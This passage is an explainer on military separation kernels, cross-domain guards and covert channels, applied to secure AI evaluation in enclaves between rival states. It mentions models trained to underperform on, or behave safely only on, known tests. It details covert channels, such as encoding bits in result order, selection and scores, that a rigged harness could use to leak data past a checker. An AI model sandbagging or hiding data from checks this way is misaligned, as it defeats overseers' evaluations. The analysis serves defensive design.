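# Separation kernels and cross-domain guards as precedents for running rival states' code in one enclave

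## Multilevel security and the problem of two distrustful parties on one machine

Multilevel security means handling data of several classification levels in one computer system without letting information flow from higher levels to lower ones. The United States military took up the problem in the late 1960s. The work produced the separation kernel, which divides one computer into isolated compartments, and the guard, which inspects whatever passes between networks.

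A similar problem has since appeared in the testing of artificial intelligence (AI). A developer wants to keep its AI model secret and an outside evaluator wants to keep its tests secret, but the tests have to run on the model. Companies have begun running such tests inside an *enclave*, a hardware-protected computing environment that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. Rival states that wanted to check each other's models would face the same problem with much less goodwill. Defense agencies have spent half a century connecting computers whose secrets must not mix, assuming that someone is trying to steal those secrets, so their record is a natural place to look for guidance.

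### Levels, compartments and two rules

The US government sorts sensitive documents into levels, from Unclassified up through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. It also sorts some of them into *compartments*, such as the one for nuclear weapons data. To read a document, a person needs a high enough clearance and admission to every compartment it belongs to.

Early military computers did not need to enforce multilevel security internally. They traditionally relied on isolation, which meant putting the whole system in a place that intruders could hardly enter, according to *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the report of a Defense Department task force. Isolation was no longer enough once time-sharing computers served many people at once through terminals in different rooms or buildings, with all their programs and data in the same main memory. In 1972, an Air Force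 panel under the consultant James Anderson found that every "tiger team" that had tried to get around the security controls of an existing system had succeeded, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of the field. The panel also found that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely mix classification levels on one machine.

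The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) set out three conditions for it. It must be complete, so that no access goes unchecked; isolated, so that no other software can alter it; and correct, so that it performs its function and no other. Engineers put the monitor's software into a small core of the operating system, the security kernel, because a small program is easier to examine. One early demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions.

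A reference monitor needs rules to apply. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research contractor Mitre, worked out the standard ones in the early 1970s. Give every program and every file a label made up of a level and a set of compartments. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. The Bell-LaPadula rules are then:

- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
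- No writing down: whatever a program writes to must have a label that dominates the labels of everything the program is reading.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and obeys the rules at every change of state.

At an air base, planners might keep tomorrow's missions on a Secret system while supply clerks order fuel on an Unclassified one. The rule against reading up stops a clerk from opening a mission plan. The rule against writing down is needed because an office trusts its cleared staff not to copy secrets into ordinary memos, but it can't trust every program they run. A *Trojan horse* is a program that does its advertised job and secretly does something else. If an enemy agent hid one in the planning software, it would run with a planner's clearance and could read every plan, but the rule against writing down would stop it from copying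 a plan into a file that the clerks can open.

### Why every useful system needs an exception

But the planners have to order fuel, and the quantity depends on the missions. A program that calculates the quantity from the plans may write its answer only to a Secret file, which the clerks cannot read, so an air base that followed both rules strictly could not fuel its missions.

Somebody therefore has to release high information to the low side, which is called *downgrading*. In a computer, a *trusted component* does this. It is a program allowed to move information against the general rule. "Trusted" means only that secrecy depends on the program, so its designers have to show that it is correct. They need such components even when they don't intend to release any high information. MacKenzie and Pottinger's example is the print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printers.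 It has to read Top Secret files, so the rule against writing down would bar it from filling an Unclassified print queue. The designers have to exempt it and then show that it never mixes Top Secret and Unclassified data.

Each exemption gives the designers more to verify, and the theorem about the two rules does not help them verify it. Downgrading is the harder case because the component actually passes information down. A program can check that a fuel order contains a date and a number, but deciding whether 400,000 litres on a Tuesday gives away a raid takes judgment. The air force can settle the question by asking an officer who is allowed to see both the plan and the order.

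### Guards, diodes, kernels and leaks

A *security domain* is a set of computers, data and users under one security policy and one owner. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), quotes the official US definition, which requires a domain to be "administered by a single authority". The air base has two domains, planning and supply.

A *guard* is a trusted device between two security domains that inspects each message and passes, changes or blocks it. The base's guard would accept a date and a quantity from the planning side and block anything else. Guards in service also use cruder, more general filters. A blog post, *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008), lists virus scanners, "dirty word" filters that search for forbidden terms, and converters that reduce word-processor documents to plain text. The US government officially calls guards, and similar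 products that control access or transfer between domains, *cross-domain solutions*.

A *data diode* is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The base could use one to send fuel stock levels up to the planners. Nothing can come back through it, not even an acknowledgment that the figures arrived, so it is no use for the fuel order.

A *separation kernel*, an idea of the computer scientist John Rushby, is a minimal operating system core that divides one computer into isolated *partitions*, which act like separate machines, and allows only configured flows between them. With one partition for planning, one for supply and one for the guard's software, the kernel would let data pass from planning to the guard and from the guard to supply, with no path around the guard. The kernel enforces these flows without checking whether the data is Secret or concerns fuel, because the guard's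 software handles the content.

Information can also leak through a *covert channel*, a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. Suppose that planning and supply share a computer, and programs on both sides can open an Unclassified price list. To avoid garbled files, the operating system blocks changes to the list while another program is reading it. A Trojan horse on the planning side can hold the list open to signal a one and leave it alone to signal a zero. A cooperating program on the supply side keeps trying to edit the list and notes each refusal. Neither program breaks a Bell-LaPadula rule. The Trojan horse could also use timing to signal, by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment.

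A *side channel* leaks information without a cooperating sender. If the shared computer slows down whenever the planners prepare a large raid, a clerk can infer that one is coming, even though the planning software contains no malicious code.

Both kinds of leak are hard to remove because programs that share a machine affect one another's use of it. A 1976 theoretical analysis showed that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether information can escape. In that decade, builders of secure systems settled for slowing covert channels to what one influential project called "acceptable bandwidths".

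The fuel order can also carry a hidden message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which introduced the term "covert channel", considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. One way it could do so is by encoding data in the amount of the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. At the air base, an order for any whole number of litres below one million has a million possible values, enough for about 20 bits of hidden information. If the guard rounds every order to the nearest 10,000 litres, about 100 values remain, or fewer than seven bits. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill would still leak between a few bits and some tens of bits. To prevent any leak through the bill, the customer would have to determine the amount in advance, and the owner could then accept or refuse the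 job.

### Certification and authorization

*Certification* is an expert body's finding that a product meets stated requirements. *Authorization* is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk of using a product at a particular site. A laboratory may therefore certify a guard that the air base's authorizing official then refuses, because the base has configured it badly or because the missions are too sensitive for any remaining risk.

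In US practice, they are separate steps. New cross-domain solutions go through laboratory testing under an office of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. As Adam describes it, a full laboratory assessment covers every feature of the product, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. Further tests follow at the site, along with a risk assessment of the device as installed. If a device connects networks overseen by different officials, several of them may have to approve it.

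As early as 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA told a computer conference that the "appropriate authority" must approve the software that controls a shared machine. In the armed services that meant a security officer, and in a company the management. "Who can tell who is in charge in a university?" Peters added. The question is harder to answer for two rival governments, which have no shared authority to approve the software.

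### Two owners, one enclave

In the modern problem, a *model owner* supplies a confidential AI model and the serving code that runs it. An *evaluator* supplies confidential tests and a test harness, the program that runs the tests on the model and scores the answers. All of this runs in one enclave, and only a result that both sides have agreed on may leave it. Neither side will let the other read its code.

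Until recently, either the evaluator had to hand over the test questions or the model owner had to hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, as Isaac, Messing and Lum describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Either loss is serious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the tests could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. A state that wanted to hide a dangerous capability would have good reason to do this.

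An enclave partly solves this problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the mechanism behind a recent pilot. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that operates the computer cannot read it. The chip also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the running software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and sends its data only if they match. The paper gives the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that reads two numbers, prints who has more and deletes everything. Both check the fingerprint before typing in their balances.

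The millionaires can rely on the fingerprint because they have both read the program. When a model owner and an evaluator hide code from each other, the fingerprint shows only that nobody has swapped the program for another, not what the program does. Trask and colleagues propose that both sides must approve before any code runs, but that each may redact parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

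That closes the direct way out, but data can still leak through the result, as it could through the bill in Lampson's example. If the result goes to the evaluator, a rigged harness with access to the weights could hide pieces of them in the score. If it also goes to the model owner, rigged serving code could leak test questions by skewing the answers. A score in whole percentage points can carry fewer than seven bits per run, but a transcript of the model's answers can carry far more, and the leaks add up over repeated runs.

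Computer scientists recognized early that two parties may each distrust the other. Schroeder's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility* (1972), described hardware that would let such subsystems share a computation while staying protected from one another. A decade later, Chaum's *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups* (1982) considered organizations that do not trust one another. Lampson noted that a program's owner also needs protection from the customer, since the program may be proprietary, but did not pursue the point.

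Classic multilevel security restricts the flow of information in one direction. The planners' secrets must not reach the clerks, but the planners may see all the clerks' fuel records. In the enclave, neither party may see the other's secrets. Compartments fit this case better, because members of two compartments can be barred from each other's files. But if each party has its own compartment, the Bell-LaPadula rules prevent both from reading the result. If the model is in compartment M and the tests are in compartment T, a score depends on both and must be labeled with both. The model owner is cleared only for M and the evaluator only for T, so neither may read the score. All of the system's useful output therefore requires an exception to the rules, a downgrade to both parties at once. A government with this problem between two of its own compartments could appoint an officer cleared for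 both, but rival states have no such officer.

### Four questions for the military record

Guards and separation kernels served many purposes, and four questions help to establish how much any one of them can teach about the enclave.

An air force uses a cross-domain guard because it fears a Trojan horse or a careless planner, but both sides of the guard still want the aircraft to fly. In an enclave running rival states' code, each side would distrust the other. A device that has only been used where one side is distrustful has not been tested under those conditions.

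When one government certifies a system, it can send its own experts to examine the design in secret and bind every user to their verdict. Rival states would need a verdict that both believe, and their doubts would extend to the hardware. The guarantees that Trask and colleagues describe hold as long as the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator do not collude. They name AMD and Intel as processor makers that users have to trust. Both companies are American, so the Chinese government might reasonably regard such collusion as the main threat.

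Dates and rounded quantities are easy to check by machine before they cross the boundary between the two parties. Free text, images and computer code are much harder to check, and the more the boundary has to let through, the more its safety depends on judgment about content.

A proof covers only the routes included in its model. The Bell-LaPadula rules do not cover the shared price list, the slow computer, or a user who carries a file around the guard on a memory stick.

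## The first guards: ACCAT Guard and the CIA's RECON Guard

American contractors built the first guards in the late 1970s and early 1980s so that people on one network could query a more sensitive database on another. The ACCAT Guard required a human officer to review every reply before release. The CIA's RECON Guard instead relied on a release decision made when each record entered the database, and used cryptography to check that nobody had altered the record since.

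### Human review in the ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard was named after a military command-and-control testbed. The Navy and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded it. The contractor Logicon built it on KSOS, an operating system with a security kernel.

Walker describes a KSOS guard of this type that sits between two ordinary commercial database systems, one more highly classified than the other. When a user on the low side sends a query, the guard passes it to the high side. The reply may contain information that the user is not cleared for, so an operator or a program on the guard *sanitizes* it by removing that information. The security kernel then presents the result to a Security Watch Officer, who decides its classification. If the officer rates it low enough, the guard forwards it to the low side. Otherwise it goes back for more sanitizing.

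This process is only as fast as the officer. In 1981 the consultancy of James Anderson, whose panel had proposed the reference monitor, considered human review for a busy CIA database. It rejected the idea because delays would pile up until response times "border on the infinite" (James P. Anderson Co., *On the Feasibility of Connecting RECON to an External Network*).

An officer who judges the meaning of a reply can also miss a message hidden in it. A Trojan horse in the high database could encode the message in details that don't affect the meaning, such as the order of a list or the choice between two synonyms. An accomplice on the low side who knew the code could then read it after the officer approved the reply.

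The ACCAT Guard is not known to have entered operational service. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, describes it as too incomplete to evaluate, with certification for multilevel use still planned. Landwehr also reports that KSOS fell far short of its developers' goal of about half the speed of ordinary Unix. The program in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981) lists Logicon's talk on the guard under research and development.

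### Sealing records in the RECON Guard

RECON was the CIA's index of intelligence reports from US intelligence agencies, with about 3.5 million records in 1981. The CIA wanted to open it to analysts elsewhere through COINS, a network that linked the agencies. Everyone on COINS held a Top Secret clearance, but some RECON records came from agencies that did not want them shared.

The CIA also doubted the other agencies' vetting, because the military services did not give their people polygraph tests. It could not vouch for its own computers either, because it did not check the software updates that manufacturers supplied. James P. Anderson Co. therefore advised the agency to assume that the software contained *trapdoors*, hidden entry points that an outsider could activate. A separate computer for the releasable records would have cost $2 million to $5 million. The firm proposed a guard for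 $250,000 to $300,000, using an idea it credited to Roger Schell, an Air Force officer.

The contractor Sytek began building a prototype in 1982. Its final report is in the same declassified file as the CIA's *RECON/Guard Confidence Tests* (1983), and describes a procedure with five steps:

1. A security officer defines categories of releasable records by the contents of certain fields, such as the classification and dissemination codes, and chooses a secret key for each category. A dedicated computer writes these to memory chips, which go into the guard hardware.
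2. A device called the Update Guard reads each new record from magnetic tape. If the record fits a category, the device computes a 64-bit seal over the whole record, including its labels, and attaches it. If not, it attaches a blank seal.
3. RECON stores the records with their seals. It never holds the keys.
4. A COINS user sends a query through a second device, the Online Guard. RECON searches its files and returns the records that match.
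5. The Online Guard checks that each record fits a category it may release, computes the seal again and compares it with the attached one. If they agree, the record goes out. If they don't, the guard sends the record to a monitor for the security staff and tells the user nothing.

To compute a seal, the device divides the record into 64-bit blocks *P*₁, *P*₂, … *P*ₙ. It combines each block with the result for the block before and encrypts the combination under the secret key *K*:

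*C*ᵢ = *E*ₖ(*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *C*₀ is a second secret number, *E* is the Data Encryption Standard, the US government cipher of the time, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The last result, *C*ₙ, is the seal. Because each result feeds into the next, changing any bit of the record changes about half the bits of the seal. If a subverted RECON relabeled a restricted record as releasable, or pasted secret text into a harmless one, it would have to guess the new seal, with about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

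The seal allowed the CIA to leave RECON itself untrusted. Sytek reduced the trusted part of the guard further by dividing the guard among three circuit boards. One board talked to the network, one talked to RECON, and a master board between them did the checking. Because Sytek modified the outer boards so that they could not start a transfer, data could pass between them only through the master. Only the software on the trusted boards then needed verification. Sytek verified it with careful prose arguments, from the security policy down to the program code, and acknowledged that the method was open to human error.

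This simplicity kept users from working with RECON interactively. RECON generated messages such as record counts on the spot, so no device could have sealed them in advance. Users had to send complete queries and accept whole records.

The CIA's *RECON Security Mechanism Development Project (Conclusion of Initial Phase)* (1981) records another consultant's objections. If anyone put sealing software on the RECON computer, perhaps to process the millions of existing records, an intruder there could seal anything. A single key used indefinitely would also give codebreakers plenty of material, and changing it would mean resealing every record. Sytek's design partly addressed these objections with separate sealing hardware and several keys. The CIA's project manager concluded that no mechanism could remove all risk of a spill and that the guard was the best option available.

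The design also depended on one security officer whom everyone accepted, because whoever held a key could make any record releasable. Two rival states could each hold a key and require both seals, but then each would have to inspect what it sealed or trust a program to do so.

### What the CIA tested

The CIA test plan of January 1983 called for a "Trap-Door program" that would run on the RECON computer and behave as a subverted RECON might. It would flip single bits in sealed records, overwrite text and send false error messages. Testers would also unplug the guard, cut its power and swap its circuit boards in the middle of a transmission. The guard was supposed to release nothing unauthorized during any of these tests.

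One test was meant to find clandestine hardware, such as a tap. Inspectors would check each component on the circuit boards against what should be there, and compare the microprocessors under magnification with a description of the proper chip layout. They would use infrared only if the equipment was available. The plan attached to the 1984 test report does not list this inspection, so it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Checking the chips by eye was at least conceivable for the guard's Intel 8086 processors, which had about 29,000 transistors each. A current AI chip has tens of billions or more, far too many to inspect this way.

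The CIA's security staff tested the prototype in May and June 1984 and recommended certifying that it had passed. Sytek reported that the guard had not failed its security function in any test, including those by outsiders. Sytek counted James P. Anderson Co. as an "impartial" tester, but that firm had proposed the design, so a rival state would be unlikely to accept it as independent.

The security staff had large reservations about their recommendation. They had tested the guard on a simulated network with a database of only 2,000 records, and they wanted extensive trials with the live systems before anyone relied on it. They also noted that the guard "does not address the Trojan Horse issue" and that there were no known Trojan horses in RECON or its operating system. Three years earlier, the case for building a guard had rested on the assumption that RECON's software could not be trusted.

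The RECON Guard is not known to have entered service either. An August 1984 cover slip on Smith's *Preliminary CIRS Security Plan* (1984) mentions that an "operational Guard" would go to a planned retrieval system for the intelligence agencies. That shows an intention to use one, but according to the plan, the first part of that system was not due until late 1985.

### Leaks through genuine messages

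A seal proves that a record is genuine and releasable, but not why the database sent it, so a subverted database can encode information in its choice of which records to send.

In 1981, James P. Anderson Co. described a simple way for RECON to leak data through the guard. RECON had to tell users when a query contained a mistake, so the firm proposed sealing a fixed set of error messages in advance. A subverted RECON could then send one message for a zero and another for a one, and the guard would pass both. The firm first estimated the leak at 0.085 bits per second, slow enough that a secret record of 300 characters would take almost eight hours. In April it issued a correction. It had assumed that the COINS interface, on the far side of the guard, forwarded each message as it arrived, but the interface collected a whole response and sent it in large packets. The true rate was 12 to 16 bits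 per second, more than 140 times the estimate, and the record could escape in about three minutes. The firm suggested storing about a dozen standard messages in the guard itself, which could then count them and detect an unusual number.

Genuine records can carry a code in the same way. In one test the CIA planned, RECON would send 26 valid records, one for each letter of the alphabet, and then repeat the 25th, the 15th, the 21st and eleven more. Read as letters, the repeats spell YOUHAVEBEENHAD. The plan called for the guard to shut down at the first repeat, but it also included the comment that a guard that did so "would be in error of some kind", since a single repeated record is not evidence of an attack. A limit on repeats or response length was supposed to catch the rest.

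Notes from later that month call this kind of leak one of the most formidable problems in connecting a sensitive database to an untrusted network. They recommend that the guard hold back each response and shuffle its records before release. They also describe an attack that survives shuffling, in which the database selects records that have a letter of the message in one agreed field and a character marking that letter's position in another. The receiver sorts the records by the second field and reads the message from the first. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning analyzed the general weakness in a 1984 paper on cryptographic checksums. A malicious database can signal through its selection of valid records and through their order.

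Ten different records can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so their order can leak log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. Leaking a secret 300-character record (2,400 bits) this way would take about 110 responses. The choice of records can leak more. If 1,000 releasable records match a query and the database may return any ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, which can leak up to 77.8 bits.Order and selection together can leak nearly 100 bits per response, enough to leak the secret record in about 25 responses. Shuffling the records stops only the leak through their order, so up to 77.8 bits per response can still leak.

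The CIA notes suggest a more thorough solution, in which the database would hold encrypted text and a few unencrypted search terms. The guard would remove the search terms and decrypt the text on its way out. A Trojan horse could not select records by their text, because it could not read the text. But the scheme would have required extensive changes to RECON, and the notes propose it only for new databases.

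Sytek was less concerned, arguing that the guard left so little capacity for such signals that a spy would do better to carry the information out by hand, which ordinary security procedures dealt with well. This argument is reasonable for a CIA employee but weaker between rival states, where the receiver may have nobody inside the other side's building to carry information out.

### Signed test results

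An enclave could use the same kind of seal. Suppose an evaluator's test harness runs 1,000 tests on a confidential model, and trusted software signs each result. The harness cannot alter a result without invalidating its signature, but it can choose which ten results to release and in what order. If it also has access to the model's weights, it can hide almost 100 bits about them in that choice. This is a tiny fraction of the weights, but two such releases could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

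Selecting which results to release can also make the evaluation misleading. James P. Anderson Co. called the RECON scheme "fail-safe" because a record that lost its seal would stay inside. A missing record is a safe failure for a database of secrets, but it may not be for a safety evaluation. A harness that released only the model's good answers could make a dangerous model look harmless, even though every released result had a valid signature.

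The two parties can prevent both problems by agreeing on a list of tests before the run and having the trusted software release all the results in that order. They also need a rule for tests that crash. If the software may report "no result" for individual tests, the harness can signal up to 1,000 bits by choosing which of 1,000 tests to crash, the same trick as with RECON's error messages. If a single missing result blocks the whole release, a deliberate crash can signal only one bit per run, apart from any signal in its timing, and the parties can limit the number of runs.

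## Rushby's encryption device and the MILS architecture

Sytek kept the trusted part of the RECON Guard small by dividing the work among three circuit boards and controlling the connections between them. Shortly before, in 1981, John Rushby of the University of Newcastle upon Tyne had proposed a similar division as a general way to design secure computers. The designer first plans the system as a set of separate machines joined by wires, then runs them on one computer under a kernel that reproduces the separation. Defense contractors later developed this idea into an approach called MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security.

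### Kernels with too many exceptions

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) started from the trusted components that had accumulated around security kernels. On KSOS, the operating system under the ACCAT Guard, these included the print spooler, backup tools and parts of the network software. A proof about the kernel did not cover them, and the Bell-LaPadula model provided no criteria for verifying them.

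The ACCAT Guard was an extreme case because its purpose was to pass messages down after an officer had reviewed them, and KSOS prohibited all downward flow. Logicon therefore had to write trusted components to get around the kernel, and verifying them took far more resources than planned. Rushby could not see what the kernel contributed to the guard's security.

Rushby blamed the attempt to impose one policy on every part of a machine. A print spooler needs rules about printing, such as putting the right classification on each cover page and never mixing two jobs. A guard needs different rules for each direction. Rushby therefore wanted designers to imagine each component in its own box, wired only to what it needs, and to write rules for that component alone. If every user has a private computer wired only to a shared file server, the server is the only machine that must enforce the classification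 levels. The private computers can run any software, since they can reach one another only through the server.

### The encryption device and its bypass

Rushby's main example was a device that sits between a computer holding secrets and a network that outsiders can read. The *red* side of the device receives unencrypted packets from the computer, a cipher unit encrypts them, and the *black* side sends them out.

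Each packet has a body containing the data and a header containing the destination. The network's switches have to read the header to route the packet, so the device encrypts only the body and sends the header from red to black by a second path, the bypass.

The red side needs a full set of networking software, which is too large to verify, and a Trojan horse in it could disguise secret text as headers and send it over the bypass. Rushby put a small checking component, which he called a censor, on the bypass to block anything that does not have the form of a legitimate header. The censor and the cipher unit, which Rushby treated as trusted hardware, are the only components that have to be trusted. The red and black software can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, provided that no other path connects the two sides.

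The Bell-LaPadula rules cannot express that condition. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) points out that multilevel policies are transitive. If they let information flow from red to the censor and from the censor to black, they also let it flow directly from red to black, which the device must prevent.

Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level. Suppose the network has 256 possible destinations and the red side sends 100 packets per second. A Trojan horse that chooses the destinations can signal 8 bits with each packet, or 800 bits per second, using valid headers. The censor has no way to check whether a user meant to send a packet to address 17. It could limit destination changes to one per second, which would cut the leak to 8 bits per second but also slow down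 honest users. Even at that rate, the Trojan horse could leak about 14,000 words of English in a day.

US guidance would tolerate such a leak. According to *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011), it accepted covert storage channels below 10 bits per second, called for auditing those between 10 and 100, and required designers to close any faster channels. The paper describes a real encryption device of this general kind. Its developers made all messages the same length, so that length could not carry a signal, and sent random dummy messages to obscure the timing.

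The developers had forgotten about pings, the short queries that network routers send to check whether a computer is working. A classified computer could not answer an unclassified router without sending something unencrypted across the device. The developers therefore had the black side return a stock answer. Nothing crossed the device, but the answer no longer showed whether the computer behind it was working. After seven years of development, management cut the funding just before certification, on the grounds that the device had no market.

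### Proof of separability

Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed running the components on one processor under a separation kernel. A British defense laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, had already built one for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It took up only about 5,000 words of memory because its designers had left out most of what an operating system does. Each partition had a fixed area of memory and permanent control of its own devices. The partitions took turns, each running until it gave up the processor. The designers banned direct memory access, a common technique in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, because it bypasses the processor's memory protection.

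A kernel like this has to make sharing undetectable, so that each partition behaves as if it had a private machine. Rushby called the proof of this *proof of separability*.

The permitted wires complicate the proof, because showing that there are no channels except certain ones is harder than showing that there are none. Rushby solved this by cutting the wires on paper. In software, a wire is an area of memory, X, that one partition writes and another reads. The prover replaces X with X₁ wherever the sender uses it and with X₂ wherever the receiver does. If the two partitions are now completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

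To show that they are isolated, let *s* be the state of the whole machine and Φᵣ(*s*) the part of it that the red partition can see. Two conditions apply to the processor's operations:

- When the machine performs an operation *op* for red, red sees exactly what a private machine would have done: Φᵣ(*op*(*s*)) = *op*ᵣ(Φᵣ(*s*)), where *op*ᵣ is the private machine's version of the operation.
- When the machine performs an operation for another partition, red sees no change: Φᵣ(*op*(*s*)) = Φᵣ(*s*).

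Four more conditions cover devices and the order of execution. An input's effect on red may depend only on what red could already see and on red's own part of the input. Red's outputs and the next operation the machine performs for red may depend only on what red can see. The prover has to establish all six conditions for every partition.

Information flow analysis, the standard method at the time, could not verify even a switch between partitions. To switch from red to black, the kernel saves red's register contents and loads black's. The analysis labeled each variable with its owner and rejected any operation for red that touched black's variables, so it rejected the switch even though nothing leaks. Rushby's conditions allow the switch because they concern what each partition can observe, and neither can observe the other's values.

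The conditions do not cover time, however, so a red program could still signal to a black one by keeping the processor busy. The British kernel left this channel open because it let each partition run until it gave up the processor. Giving every partition a fixed time slot largely closes the channel but slows the system somewhat.

### The MILS architecture

By the late 1990s, processors and kernels were becoming fast enough to switch partitions tens of thousands of times per second, and engineers began to consider separation kernels for much more than encryption. *Separation and Integration in MILS (The MILS Constitution)* (Rushby, 2008) describes the resulting approach in two steps.

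The designer first draws a *policy architecture*, a diagram in which each box is a component with its own memory and each arrow is a one-way channel. Information may pass only along the arrows. The designer keeps splitting boxes until the trusted ones are as few and as simple as possible. In the encryption device, the censor might need to pass only the destination instead of the whole header. The black side would then build a new header, which would leave a Trojan horse fewer fields to hide data in.

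An arrow lets the receiver read only one small area of the sender's memory, called a port. This restriction is essential because the black side could otherwise read headers that the censor had not yet checked.

In the second step, the designers decide which boxes will share hardware. The cipher could be a separate device, while the red software, the black software, the censor and the cipher's driver run in four partitions of one processor. The red and black partitions could even run Windows. If all the software ran together on an ordinary operating system, the designers would have to show that the whole operating system was correct, along with its networking software and utilities. In the MILS version, they have to show this only for the cipher and its driver, the censor, a small support library and the kernel, which Rushby puts at a few thousand lines of code.

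MILS also has four requirements for any component that enforces a policy, known by the acronym NEAT. An early statement of them is in Beckwith and Vanfleet, in *High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems*, a 2004 presentation by a software executive and an NSA analyst. Tverdyshev, Blasum and colleagues (2013), in *MILS Architecture*, define each one, and the censor illustrates them:

- Non-bypassable: nothing can get around the component. Data can pass from red to black only through the censor or the cipher.
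- Evaluatable: the component is small and simple enough for a proof of correctness to be practical and affordable.
- Always invoked: the component checks every header, not just a sample.
- Tamperproof: nobody can change the component or its configuration data without authorization.

These are close to the 1972 conditions for a reference monitor, which had to be complete, isolated and correct. Rushby (1984) observed in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that only correctness is a property of the monitor itself, while completeness and isolation depend on its surroundings. A separation kernel provides those surroundings, so the censor's developers can concentrate on making the censor correct.

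The F-22 and F-35 fighters were among the military programs that had adopted MILS by 2008, according to Rushby's *MILS and the Central Role of Policy Architecture In High Assurance Security*. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a MILS guard built on a Rockwell Collins processor with a formally proven separation kernel. Its designers put the core guard function in a separate partition from start-up and auditing so that they could analyze it by itself. As late as 2013, Tverdyshev and colleagues noted that no standard defined MILS.

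### Partitions for a model owner and an evaluator

An AI evaluation in an enclave could use a similar design. One partition would hold the model owner's weights and serving code, and another the evaluator's tests and harness. Test questions would pass from the evaluator's partition to the model owner's, and answers would come back. The harness would send its score to a third partition, the result checker, which would have the only channel out of the enclave. The checker might release one whole number from 0 to 100 per run and block everything else.

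| Component | Who may keep it secret | Who has to trust it to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and serving code | Model owner | Model owner only |
| Tests and harness | Evaluator | Evaluator only |
| Result checker | Nobody | Both |
| Separation kernel and its configuration | Nobody | Both |
| Processor and other chips | Their manufacturers | Both |

Separation kernels suit this case because no one has to read the code in the partitions. Rushby mentions program analysis as another way to show that programs sharing a processor do not leak information to each other, but it works only if all the programs can be inspected. That rules out proprietary software, and it would also rule out a rival state's secret code.

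Partitions also limit what a rigged harness can steal. A harness in its own partition can read the model's answers but not its weights, so it can hide in the score only what the answers reveal. The answers may be long and hard to check, but they stay inside the enclave. Partitions do not stop rigged serving code from leaking test questions through the score, because the model needs the questions to answer them. Like the censor, the result checker can confirm that 73 is a permitted score but not that it carries no hidden information. Releasing only "pass" or "fail" would reduce the leak to one bit per run.

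The encryption device had only one owner, who wanted it to work. In the enclave, either party might want a false result. The model owner could load a safer model than the one it uses, and the evaluator could write a harness that fails every model. The kernel would hide either fraud, so the parties would need separate evidence that the model and the scoring are genuine.

Any service that both partitions share also has to be trusted. Rushby's 1984 paper points out that a program can signal to a shared file system through the order of its permitted requests, much as RECON could signal through the order of its records. The file system could then pass the message to the other partition.

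Hardware poses a similar problem. AI chips depend on direct memory access, which the British kernel's designers banned. Modern processors can confine a device's access to one partition's memory, but both parties then have to trust the circuit that does this. Even then, the partitions may share *caches*, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and Rushby warns that these provide fairly fast covert channels.

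The policy architecture does not require a single machine, though. The parties could return to Rushby's starting point and put the model, the tests and the checker on three computers joined by cables that both sides have inspected. That would remove the leaks through a shared processor, but each party would have to be sure the other could not tamper with its computer.

### Certified parts and uncertified systems

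Two components can each meet their specifications and still leak when connected. In the encryption device, the black side must signal when it is ready for more data, so the designer adds return channels from black to the censor and from the censor to red. The censor's developers may assume that these channels carry signals only toward red and leave them unchecked. If the channels' builders make them two-way, red can use them to send data to black without the censor inspecting it.

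In practice, systems often lost their certification when their components were integrated. In the mid-2000s, Weissman and Levin surveyed a dozen security products under development. All appeared to meet the official requirement for evaluation, but each needed additional untrusted code to work in its environment, so none of the complete systems was certified.

Certifiers have traditionally dealt with this by examining complete systems. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers (Rushby 2007, *Compositional Certification for MILS*). MILS was supposed to create a market in certified components from competing suppliers, and buyers would save little if each new system needed a full examination. Yet in slides from 2008, Rushby acknowledged that it had not been clear how certified MILS components would combine into a certified system.

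The proposed answer was *compositional certification*. The certificate for each component would state what the component guarantees at its interfaces and what it assumes about its surroundings. The company assembling the system would then show that the guarantees and assumptions fit together, without looking inside the components again. Boettcher and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. The maker of each trusted component, such as the censor, shows that it obeys its own rules.
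2. The system's assembler shows that these rules, combined with the layout of boxes and arrows, produce the security policy of the whole.
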